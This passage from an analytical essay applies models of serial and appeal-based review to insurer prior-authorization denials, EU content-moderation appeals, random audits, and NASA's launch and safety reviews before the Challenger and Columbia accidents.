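The prospect of an appeal can also change the first decision. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, studies a judge who wants to depart from the correct decision, perhaps because of a bias or a bribe. Suppose the correct award is $100,000 and an appeal costs each side $10,000. The claimant will appeal any award below $90,000, and the defendant any award above $110,000. A judge who favors the claimant and would like to award $150,000 will therefore award only $110,000. No appeals take place in this model because the judge can foresee them, and cheaper appeals bring decisions closer to the correct one.

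Shavell concludes that society should pay the whole cost of appeals in this basic model, because free appeals are a stronger threat and nobody actually appeals. This is hard to combine with charging a fee to keep out weak appeals. He notes that the conclusion changes if judges cannot predict who will appeal, because appeals then occur and use up resources. Most real appeal systems fit this second case.

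The result also depends on both sides having a right to appeal. Shavell's example of a one-sided system is the Social Security Administration, where a person can contest a refusal of benefits but nobody contests an award. If only the claimant could appeal in the calculation above, the judge would have to award at least $90,000 but could go as high as he liked.

Appeals that reopen only rejections may make reviewers more lenient, although Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers should usually be stricter when their rejections get a second chance. A reviewer who is embarrassed by reversals, or whose employer counts them, can avoid them by approving anything doubtful. An organization that wants to keep its standards should not judge reviewers by their reversals on appeal unless it also checks what they approve.

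### Submitting the same item again

Submitting a rejected item elsewhere works like an appeal, except that it need not stop after one or two rounds. Suppose an item must pass two reviewers in series, and both accept a bad item only 4 percent of the time. If the owner of a bad item can submit it to ten such panels, each judging independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about one-third. With six tries, a bad item is already more likely to be accepted than it would be by a single reviewer whose decision is final.

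A limited number of tries can still be useful. The table assumes that the owner of every rejected item tries again as often as the rules allow.

| Submissions allowed | False rejections | False approvals | Harm at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.5 | 2 | 220.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 4 | 113 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 122 |
| 10 | 0 | 17 | 335 |

Allowing one resubmission cuts the harm by about half, because good items are rejected mostly by bad luck and 81 percent of them pass on each try. After that, few good items remain rejected. Bad items make up 5 percent of the first round of submissions, 21 percent of the second and 57 percent of the third. A reviewer who knows that an item has failed twice should therefore demand much stronger evidence, but a reviewer at another journal or bank usually doesn't know about the earlier rejections.

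The calculation overstates the risk of approving a bad item if panels tend to notice the same faults. With the blind spot described earlier, which hides one bad item in ten from every reviewer, a bad item's chance of approval is higher on the first try, at 11 percent, but reaches only about 21 percent after ten tries. The calculation understates the risk if owners learn from each refusal how to hide a fault. If they learn how to repair it instead, the repaired item is a different one, and the organization should review it.

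### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is an example of an appeal system that most people don't use. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover people enrolled in Medicare, the public program that mainly serves older Americans. The insurers require prior authorization for some services, so a doctor must get their approval before the patient receives care. An insurer makes a false rejection when it refuses to cover care that it should cover, and a false approval when it agrees to pay for care that the patient doesn't need.

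KFF, a health policy research organization, published the latest full counts in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, about 470,000, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the decisions appealed, about 380,000. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed. The appeals reopened none of the 48.7 million full approvals.

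If the unchallenged denials had been wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers would have wrongly refused more than 3 million requests. A random sample suggests a much lower error rate. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, examined 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Experts in Medicare's rules reviewed the files, and physicians judged medical need in a subset. From these reviews, the office estimated that 13 percent of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. It had earlier found that insurers reversed about 75 percent of the denials appealed to them between 2014 and 2016.

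Both figures can be right because people choose which denials to appeal. If 13 of 100 denials are wrong, and people appeal four and win three, the overturn rate is 75 percent but ten wrong denials still stand. This is close to what the investigators found, since 13 percent of the denied cases met the rules and insurers had reversed only 3 percent within three months. Every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed was reversed, so appeals worked well for those who used them.

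The two figures are also based on different standards. The investigators judged each request by its file, while a doctor who appeals can add documents that were missing the first time. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the original request was incomplete. In that case, the insurer's refusal was reasonable given the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the care. Patients also wait longer for care even when their appeals succeed. One insurer in the sample refused a scan for a patient with endometrial cancer and approved it five weeks later, although the physicians judged the original request sufficient.

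Overturn rates vary widely even within this system. KFF reports 51 percent at Kaiser, where patients or doctors appealed only 1.6 percent of denials, and 95.5 percent at Centene. For skilled nursing facilities, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that 18 percent of denials were appealed and that insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials in June 2024. The American Hospital Association, summarizing a companion report, gives overturn rates of 43 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term care hospitals. The Inspector General's concern about the skilled nursing denials that nobody appealed is reasonable, because a 95 percent overturn rate is hard to explain if the first decisions were sound. That rate is a good reason to review a sample of the unappealed denials,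 but it doesn't establish how many of them were wrong.

A high overturn rate can also reflect a careful second stage. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three in which a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its denial. The Inspector General has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal more carefully, much as Shavell's judges anticipate the court above them. The 67 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 80.7 percent for 2024, because the two cover different insurers and requests.

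One-sided appeals make some sense here. Medicare pays these insurers a fixed amount per patient, so they can profit by refusing care, and appeals counteract that incentive. One-sided appeals would be much less suitable for a program whose reviewers gain from approvals.

### Complaints about content that stays online

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users appeal both approvals and rejections. When a social media platform reviews a post, approval means leaving it up, so a false approval leaves up a post that breaks the platform's rules, and a false rejection removes one that follows them. Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 20 DSA*, requires platforms to let users contest decisions free of charge for at least six months. People who reported a post can also use this process to complain if the platform decides to keep it.

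According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through these internal complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million. Users can also turn to independent dispute bodies. The figures below come from the *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, and are based on its decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

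| What the platform had done | Decisions after reviewing the content | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a user's post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Left a reported post up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |

Most of the reviewed disputes were about posts that the platform had left up, and these disputes had the highest overturn rate. A system that accepted only complaints about removals and suspensions could not have corrected any of these apparent false approvals.

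But the 63 percent does not mean that platforms are usually wrong to leave a reported post up. Campaign groups submitted many of the cases, including more than 1,000 of those the Centre reviewed, and some of the groups were collecting examples of hate speech. These groups know the rules and search for violations, so they are good at finding errors, and their cases are not representative of all decisions. The Centre overturned 84 percent of the decisions contested by digiQ, a Slovak group, but sided with the platforms in 69 percent of cases about posts reported as misinformation.

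In 72 percent of its roughly 10,300 decisions, the Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform did not supply the content. Counting these default rulings as overturned decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59 to 88 percent without any new evidence of mistakes.

The Centre's decisions are also not binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. To get a false approval corrected, a person needs both the right to complain and a reviewer who can revoke the approval.

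The Act can let people challenge approvals because a public post has readers who may object to it. Many other approvals are never seen by anyone who would object. When an insurer pays for an unnecessary scan, the patient and the doctor both wanted it, and the people who pay for it through premiums or taxes never hear about it.

### Random audits of approvals

If nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to contest an approval, the organization has to look for false approvals itself, most simply by reviewing a random sample of what it approved. Shavell compares appeals with random monitoring and finds that both can discipline a judge, but that monitoring always costs something because some of it must take place. He treats the two as alternatives. In a one-sided system, however, appeals cannot replace the monitoring of approvals, because only rejections can be appealed.

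Audits are an inefficient way to correct individual mistakes. If the organization in the standing example audits a tenth of its 865 approvals, about 87 items, on average one of them will be bad. An auditor as accurate as the first reviewer will catch it 80 percent of the time, so the audit corrects fewer than one mistake on average, compared with the 43 corrected by the 56 appeals. The auditor will also object to about nine good items. Revoking approvals whenever the auditor objects is serial review applied to a sample, and like a second reviewer in series, it is worthwhile only if c is above 10.7.

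An audit is more useful for estimating how many false approvals there are, but the auditor must be more accurate than the reviewers. About 1.2 percent of the approvals in the example are bad, but an auditor only as accurate as the reviewers would object to 10.8 percent, nearly all of them good. The Inspector General's investigators guarded against this kind of error when they sampled denials. If a physician thought an insurer had refused necessary care, a panel of three physicians had to agree before the case counted as medically necessary.

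The sample also has to be large, because bad approvals are rare. An auditor who checked 100 of the 865 approvals and never made a mistake would still find no bad items about 29 percent of the time. An organization that audits a few dozen cases a year and finds nothing wrong has learned very little about how many of its approvals are bad.

An organization could find more mistakes by auditing the cases that look most suspicious than by auditing a random sample. The Inspector General similarly recommended that CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, target the types of service that insurers had often wrongly denied. But the share of errors found in a targeted audit, like the share found on appeal, depends on how the cases were chosen. An organization that wants both corrections and a reliable error rate should also audit a random sample.

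CMS audits insurers' denials, but the Inspector General notes that CMS does not calculate the rate of inappropriate denials. The Inspector General's own study also sampled only denials, so neither the audits nor the study would detect an insurer that approved too much.

An audit can reverse a false approval only if the approved item can still be withdrawn. A platform can take down a post months after deciding to keep it, but an insurer cannot undo an unnecessary operation. When an approval takes effect at once and cannot be reversed, an audit can improve later decisions, but only a review before approval can stop the bad item.

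## Heimann's analysis of NASA's launch reviews before Challenger

Nobody can revoke a launch approval once the boosters have fired. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died. Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer (2006), in *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*, trace the loss to cold weather, which kept the rubber O-rings in one booster rocket from sealing a joint against hot gas. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, asked how far NASA's organization was responsible.

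Heimann expanded Landau's work on redundancy into a theory of organizational reliability that includes both false approvals and false rejections, then used it to study NASA before and after the Challenger accident. In a 1997 book, he compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines in the United States. Politicians tell such agencies not to hold up useful technology, but the public has little tolerance for accidents.

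NASA had reason to worry about both errors. A postponed shuttle can fly another day, so a single false rejection does little harm compared with the loss of a crew, and the cost ratio c should be very high. But a program that postpones often cannot keep its schedule. NASA had first planned Challenger's last mission for July 1985 and had postponed it several times. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, described unrelenting pressure on NASA to fly more often.

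### Adding offices in series, in parallel or in a mixture

Landau's advice to add overlapping offices leaves open how to connect them. Suppose a launch needs approval at m levels, each with one reviewer who approves with probability p. If the reviewers are independent, the launch goes ahead with probability pᵐ. The agency can double its reviewers in three ways:

- If both reviewers at every level must approve, the probability is p²ᵐ.
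- If one approval at each level is enough, it is [1 − (1 − p)²]ᵐ.
- If two separate chains review the launch and either chain can approve it, it is 1 − (1 − pᵐ)².

The table applies these formulas to three levels in the standing example.

| Arrangement | False rejections | False approvals | Harm at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer at each level | 257 | 0.4 | 265 |
| Two at each level, both must approve | 445 | under 0.01 | 445 |
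| Two at each level, either may approve | 28 | 2.3 | 75 |
| Two separate chains, either may approve | 70 | 0.8 | 86 |

All three larger agencies have six reviewers, so they would seem equally redundant if judged only by staff numbers. At c = 20 the first does nearly six times as much harm as the second. If c were 1,000, which is closer to the stakes of a launch, requiring both approvals would do the least harm of the four, at about 448 units.

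The same formulas apply to warnings, with p now the probability that a manager passes one on. In the earlier launch example, a valid warning gets through one line of three managers 51 percent of the time, and through at least one of two separate lines 76 percent of the time. If there are two managers at each level and each tells both managers above, the warning gets through 88 percent of the time, because only one manager at each level has to pass it on.

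Much of this gain disappears if the two lines share one of their three managers. The warning then gets through only 70 percent of the time. If the shared manager always thinks the problem too minor to report, the second line adds nothing.

### Four levels of launch approval

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels. At Level IV, the lowest, the contractors certified in writing that their parts of the shuttle were ready. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed those parts at the Johnson and Marshall space centers. Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama, was responsible for the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol made in Utah. Another Level III review, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, covered the launch facilities.

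The certificates then went to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Johnson (Level II). The last review, at Level I, took place about two weeks before launch under Jesse Moore, NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight. Forty-eight hours before launch, a Mission Management Team took over, and it held another meeting the day before launch.

Formally, this was serial review, since a contractor or a NASA manager could hold up the launch by refusing to certify it. NASA followed the procedure for Challenger. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol on January 9. He and Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, endorsed the certificate on January 15, and the Level I review took place the same day. The paperwork was several inches thick and did not mention a problem with the O-rings.

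The signatures were far from independent, because the upper levels relied on what the lower ones told them. In the running example, four independent reviewers would approve an average of about 0.1 bad items out of 50. If the upper three endorse whatever the first one approves, that number rises to 10, even though the organization chart is the same.

Mulloy and his colleagues knew that hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The joint between booster segments had been on NASA's list of the most critical parts since December 1982, because the second O-ring could not be relied on if the first one failed. In July 1985, an inspection found damage to both O-rings in a different joint, in the nozzle. Mulloy then placed a launch constraint on the following flights, which meant that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. But he could also waive the constraint, and he did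 so for six flights in a row. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew of the constraint or the waivers when they approved Challenger.

Moore had heard about the O-rings. He told the Commission about a review in the summer of 1985 at which the project office reported the damage to the nozzle joint and said that testing the seals at a higher pressure would reduce it. This reassurance left Moore believing that the matter was closed. Nobody told him that NASA had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded. The Commission thought that the higher pressure probably made things worse, by blowing holes in the protective putty through which hot gas could reach the rings.

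### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, the Mission Management Team decided to launch the next morning, although the forecast called for temperatures in the low twenties Fahrenheit. Team members were to call if any problem arose. Thiokol engineers had begun to worry about the cold and discussed it with Marshall managers by telephone at 5:45 p.m.

The participants disagreed about what they had heard. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol wanted to delay the launch, and he advised his superior, Stanley Reinartz, to alert Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions. He told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the concerns but did not tell Aldrich, and he later confirmed to the Commission that this had been his decision.

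A second conference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers argued that cold rubber would seal the joint more slowly. Their main evidence was a flight in January 1985, when the O-rings had been at about 53 degrees and a lot of soot had blown past them. Somebody pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had much more soot, but he could not quantify the danger when the others asked him to.

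Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. Kilminster supported him. Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by it. But Hardy also said he would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection.

At that point Thiokol had an effective veto and had used it. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend launching.

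When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read Thiokol's new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked if anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke. Thiokol's refusal had led to a challenge, a recess and a second decision, while its approval drew only one general question. As with appeals by rejected applicants, the procedure that night made it much easier to reopen a refusal than an approval.

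Some of those who stayed silent still had concerns about launching. Boisjoly had not changed his mind, but he thought the decision was management's to make. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, had spent the recess arguing with Mulloy about whether NASA could launch below 40 degrees. McDonald believed the motor had not been qualified for lower temperatures. After the conference, he told Mulloy and Reinartz that ice on the launch pad and bad weather at sea were also reasons to wait.

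Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. He reported that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, and Aldrich decided to launch anyway. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, and later testified that the joint was a Level III matter that had been resolved. At about five the next morning, he and Reinartz told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and had then agreed to launch. Lucas did not pass this on to Aldrich or Moore, because he was outside the line of command for launches.

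### Vetoes for some faults and warnings for others

The telephone call to Aldrich shows that Mulloy could report concerns to higher management. What he reported depended on NASA's Launch Commit Criteria, a list of conditions to check before launch. The rules required a discussion of the weather at sea because it was on the list, but the list did not include the temperature of the joints. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was in effect proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch.

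The same organization could therefore use both chains described at the start. If someone had anticipated and listed a problem, the launch needed a positive clearance. On the 27th, the Mission Management Team called off the launch because of high crosswinds, and on the morning of the 28th, according to Gregory and colleagues, NASA waited for ice to melt before letting the countdown continue. If a problem was not on the list, the launch would go ahead unless an objection reached Aldrich and Moore, so the process gave the least protection against unfamiliar faults.

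The engineers' objection failed at two points on its way up. Thiokol's managers replaced it with an approval, and Marshall's managers then considered the disagreement settled enough not to report. Hardy's statement suggests that if Lund had kept to his first recommendation, the launch would have been stopped without Aldrich hearing the argument. Thiokol as a company could block the launch, but its engineers could only warn their managers, so the record fits neither a pure series of vetoes nor a pure series of filters.

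The change in the burden of proof helps explain how a veto turned into an approval. Boisjoly and Lund both testified that contractors normally had to show that it was safe to fly, but that on this evening they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. In the standing example, an item that has made one unfavorable impression still has odds of 2.4 to 1 of being good, or about a 30 percent chance of being bad. With the same evidence and the same organization chart, the same reviewer should refuse the item if approval requires evidence of safety, but approve it if refusal requires proof of danger.

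A statement by Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, is ambiguous for the same reason. Allinson (1998) reports in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Rockwell said the ice kept it from assuring NASA that it was safe to fly. That statement is a refusal if every contractor must approve the launch, but it may be too weak to count if the rule requires a clear objection. The Commission found that the people who decided to launch had not clearly understood Rockwell's concern.

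The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known how widely Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. This is plausible, but people who approved a disastrous launch have reason to say that better information would have changed their minds. Lucas later added that he was speaking with the benefit of the testimony he had heard that week.

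### The safety offices between Apollo and 1986

According to the Commission, NASA had an extensive and redundant safety program during Apollo, with separate safety, reliability and quality staff looking for problems. By 1986 the safety program had become ineffective. No safety representative took part in the conference with Thiokol or sat on the Mission Management Team. After many hours of testimony, the Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

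NASA's Chief Engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the reliability and quality office had lost staff, and its head reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At Kennedy, most safety staff reported to the supervisors responsible for getting shuttles ready. Johnson had many safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's boosters.

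NASA had also removed several chances to notice the problem. Kennedy stopped inspecting O-rings on site. Until 1983, Level III had to report all problems to Level II unless they involved hardware not critical to flight. A revision that year limited the reports to problems with parts that several projects shared or that connected one project's hardware to another's. The official who proposed the change later said the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Marshall's monthly problem reports in 1984 and 1985 went to a long list of people, but not to Aldrich's office or the safety directorate at Johnson.

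An independent safety office that can stop a launch is an extra reviewer in series. An office that can only report problems adds a route for warnings, which gives NASA another chance to stop a bad launch. Weakening either kind of office makes false approvals more likely and false rejections less likely. Judging by the Commission's record, NASA moved in this direction between Apollo and 1986, although its four-level launch review still looked like a strict hierarchy.

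Warnings could still travel by several other routes, but all of them depended on people at Marshall to tell the levels above. A task force of Thiokol and Marshall engineers was studying the joint, each readiness review included a report on problems from earlier flights, and NASA's rules required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints. These routes were like the two lines with a shared manager, so counting them would make NASA look safer than it was.

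Landau and Chisholm argue that NASA's pursuit of efficiency stripped away protection and virtually guaranteed Challenger's destruction. They recommend that independent experts search every design for faults and list the ones that could destroy it. NASA's loss of safety staff partly supports their argument. But NASA had already identified the joint's fault and put the joint on such a list, and still failed to act. Problem reports continued to describe the joint as having a working backup long after the list had stopped doing so, and one tracking system still did five weeks after the accident.

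### Vaughan's account and Allinson's reply

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book on the launch decision. She argued that NASA and Thiokol came to accept damage they had once regarded as a departure from the design, a process she called the normalization of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine, engineers could examine the O-rings only after a flight, and they then fixed what they thought had gone wrong. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the repairs seemed to work and the problem came to look like an acceptable risk. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by an American health agency, compares this to status quo bias, in which people fit warnings into what they already believe.

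Vaughan called her second mechanism structural secrecy. As Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* summarizes it, the engineers did speak up, but the organization was divided so that the relevant information never came together in one place. Vaughan thought the disaster happened because managers conformed to the rules and beliefs of their workplace, not because they broke the rules or knowingly gambled with lives.

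Normalization gradually lowers every reviewer's cutoff for the same fault, creating a shared blind spot even among people who have all seen the evidence. Structural secrecy leaves reviewers with different parts of the evidence and makes the upper levels depend on what the lower levels choose to report. Adding reviewers helps little with either problem unless they bring their own standards and information.

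Robert Allinson, a philosopher, objects that Vaughan's account excuses the people who made the decision. He quotes her as writing that the decision was unlikely to have been different, given the cultures the participants belonged to, and replies that this turns managers into cogs in a machine. He also finds the account inconsistent, because Vaughan reports that top officials purposefully weakened the safety system yet calls the outcome a mistake that arose from the banality of organizational life.

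Some of Allinson's objections concern choices made long before the launch. He says that Thiokol's booster design had ranked last of four for engineering, that NASA had decided to fly without an escape system for the crew, and that nobody had told the crew about the O-rings. He also uses an argument by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, who objected to treating damage as acceptable because it had gone only a third of the way through a ring. Feynman argued that a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would show that the design was faulty, not that the bridge had a safety factor of three.

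Measurements in the Commission's report support Feynman. Before one flight in 1985, a review projected that erosion in the nozzle joint would reach at most 0.070 inches on the first ring and 0.004 on the second. The actual erosion was 0.171 and 0.032 inches. The Commission calculated that if erosion in a joint between segments exceeded the projection by the same ratio, it would reach 0.225 inches. According to Mason, Thiokol's tests had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but 0.225 is well above that. Marshall and Thiokol could not rely on a safety margin because their predictions of erosion were so inaccurate.

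Allinson accepts that Marshall's managers may have had no formal duty to report the debate at the conference, but argues that the risk to seven lives was a good reason to go beyond the rules. He could have argued more strongly that Marshall broke them. Vaughan wrote that no rules had been violated, but NASA's problem-reporting document required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints, and Marshall had not told Aldrich. Her claim is easier to defend for the night of the conference than for the preceding months. But the Commission found that NASA's reporting rules were scattered over many documents and that people disagreed about which applied.

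Allinson overstates his case when he says that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against the launch. According to the Commission, about ten engineers attended the private meeting. Boisjoly testified that nobody spoke in favor of launching, but also that nobody polled the engineers and that only he and Thompson kept objecting. Allinson also infers from the launch that NASA did not put safety first. That may be true, but the inference holds only if people who put safety first would have judged the danger correctly.

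The dispute is partly about blame, which a theory of reviewers cannot settle. Managers can be responsible for their decisions even if most people in their position would have decided the same way. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were dangerous and failed to inform their superiors. Vaughan's question of why ordinary managers acted this way is more useful than Allinson's for preventing the next accident, because replacing the managers would not have changed what their successors heard or had to report.

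### How much one accident can show

A single launch decision is weak evidence for any theory of NASA's structure. In the earlier launch example, a bad launch is 61 times as likely to go ahead under the warning chain as under three independent approvals, so the accident would be strong evidence for a warning chain over independent approvals. If the upper two approvals merely repeat the first, however, the approval chain lets a bad launch go ahead 20 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 2.4. The accident therefore fits both a warning chain and an approval chain whose members all rely on the same reviewer.

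The structure of review is also hard to infer from an organization chart. When a member of the Commission asked Mulloy why he had not taken the matter higher, he answered that he had, and named Reinartz and Lucas. Lucas was not in the official line, which ran from Mulloy through Reinartz to Aldrich and Moore, but he received Marshall's readiness briefings and said that he would have objected if he had known more. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether to count him as a reviewer, and each could cite a chart in support.

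Geurts, in a student thesis, warns that authors may pick the parts of the Challenger disaster that suit their theories. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, Slater and Pomeroy (2024) criticize explanations that rest on a single cause, such as the normalization of deviance, and use two methods of systems analysis to map how NASA and its contractors made decisions. A broader map avoids some of this selective use of evidence, but it still describes only one well-known accident.

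A theory that includes both false approvals and false rejections also predicts that a stricter NASA would have postponed more safe launches. But nobody knows which of the postponed launches would have succeeded, and the same is true of most things that reviewers reject.

The number of accidents can at least test claims about overall risk. Allinson reports that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 successful flights before Challenger did little to distinguish these estimates, since 24 flights in a row would succeed 79 percent of the time even if the risk were 1 percent per launch. One loss in 25 flights is nearly 800 times as likely under Feynman's estimate as under management's. But even after the accident, a 95 percent confidence interval for the risk runs from about 0.1 to 20 percent, which is far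 too wide to measure the effect of a change in NASA's structure.

In the boosters that NASA recovered after each flight, engineers found hot-gas damage to the joints between segments only once in the first nine missions. More than half of the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth had such damage, and all of them had passed all four levels of review. Four independent reviewers, even if each missed the danger half the time, would all have missed it on only one flight in 16. So many clearances in a row suggest that the reviewers shared the same information or the same low standard, as Vaughan thought, and that adding another reviewer who relied on Marshall's account would have made little difference.

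## NASA's safety reviews from Challenger to Columbia

After losing Challenger, NASA revised its procedures and rebuilt its safety program, and shuttles flew 87 missions without a major accident. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines why NASA had kept flying with a known foam problem and why managers judged this strike harmless despite engineers' concerns.

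### Safety staff who depended on the program they checked

NASA made many of the changes the Rogers Commission recommended. It altered the Flight Readiness Review and began to separate "in-family" problems, which engineers had seen before and believed they understood, from "out-of-family" problems, which called for closer attention. Safety staff, who had not been invited to the conference on the night before Challenger's launch, attended the meetings about Columbia's wing.

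NASA's shuttle budget and workforce shrank by 40 percent in the 1990s, according to the journalist Graham Warwick. NASA handed most shuttle operations to a contractor, United Space Alliance. It also cut its own safety staff, assuming that contractors would take over more of the safety work. The agency therefore relied more on contractors' judgement and had fewer people to check it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the remaining safety engineers depended on the program they supervised. Some people held several safety posts, and one held at least three, so there were fewer reviewers than posts. The Flight Readiness Review still required a signature from everyone responsible, which in the Board's view left nobody accountable. Each level also had to shorten the analysis it received and reach a consensus, which removed doubts as the analysis moved up.

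In the meetings about Columbia, the safety representatives listened and agreed, so they had no effect on the decisions. During the flight, somebody asked whether any safety staff had helped decide that the foam strike was harmless. The Board quotes the log entry recording that one safety engineer had been involved and had agreed.

### How foam loss became an accepted risk

NASA's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, but photographs show that it did on 65 of the 79 missions with images. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where the tank joins the orbiter. The ramp lost foam on seven of the 72 flights with good enough images, or about 10 percent.

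NASA normally classified a loss of foam from the shuttle's external tank as an In-Flight Anomaly. Before the next launch, it then had to resolve the problem or prove that the problem did not threaten the shuttle or its crew. Managers applied this rule less and less strictly. In 1992, for the first time, they launched a shuttle while a foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the tank's bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters, and the analysts who study launch photographs recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly. A panel under Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, instead gave the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause, which allowed shuttles to keep flying in the meantime. The action was due on December 5, although the next launch was planned for November 10, and managers later moved the deadline to after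 Columbia's flight.

At the Flight Readiness Review on October 31, the tank's project manager argued that the tank was safe because 112 flights, including three with known ramp losses, had not suffered dangerous damage. Three harmless losses are weak evidence, because even if one loss in four destroyed a shuttle, three in a row would do no serious harm 42 percent of the time. NASA's headquarters safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that the same area would not shed foam. The Board calls this calculation a sleight of hand, because it left out known losses and counted the right ramp, which had never lost foam. The chance of a loss on at least one of the next two flights is 2 percent if the risk per flight is 1 percent, but 19 percent at the Board's figure of 10 percent.

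Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, questioned the project's reasoning. The participants then agreed to call foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", and signed off. With the new label, they admitted that foam could be dangerous, but NASA did nothing to make the next two tanks safer.

Linda Ham, who attended that review, later chaired the Mission Management Team for Columbia's flight. On the sixth day of the flight she reread the argument and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". According to the Board, neither of them had questioned it at the time. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers approve an item when they judge it good enough, but a reviewer can also doubt the argument, say nothing and approve it anyway.

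### Three requests for pictures of the wing

The photo analysts found the strike the day after launch. None of their cameras showed clearly where the foam had hit, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. NASA engineers and managers made three separate requests:

- Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy.
- Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at Johnson, on behalf of employees who were assessing the damage.
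- Rodney Rocha, co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, asked his own superiors in Johnson's engineering directorate.

Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department, which began planning for the pictures. Austin then told Ham, who asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for images. They all said no, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham did not ask the Debris Assessment Team, which was analyzing the strike. One manager could stop all three requests, even though they had started along different routes.

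Some of the engineers learned of the refusal and took it as an answer to their own request. A manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most team members shrugged. The engineers needed images to assess the damage, but they had to show that it was serious before they could get the images. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day, a colleague in Mission Control offered to pursue the request through her own office, but he declined because he thought program managers would still have to support it.

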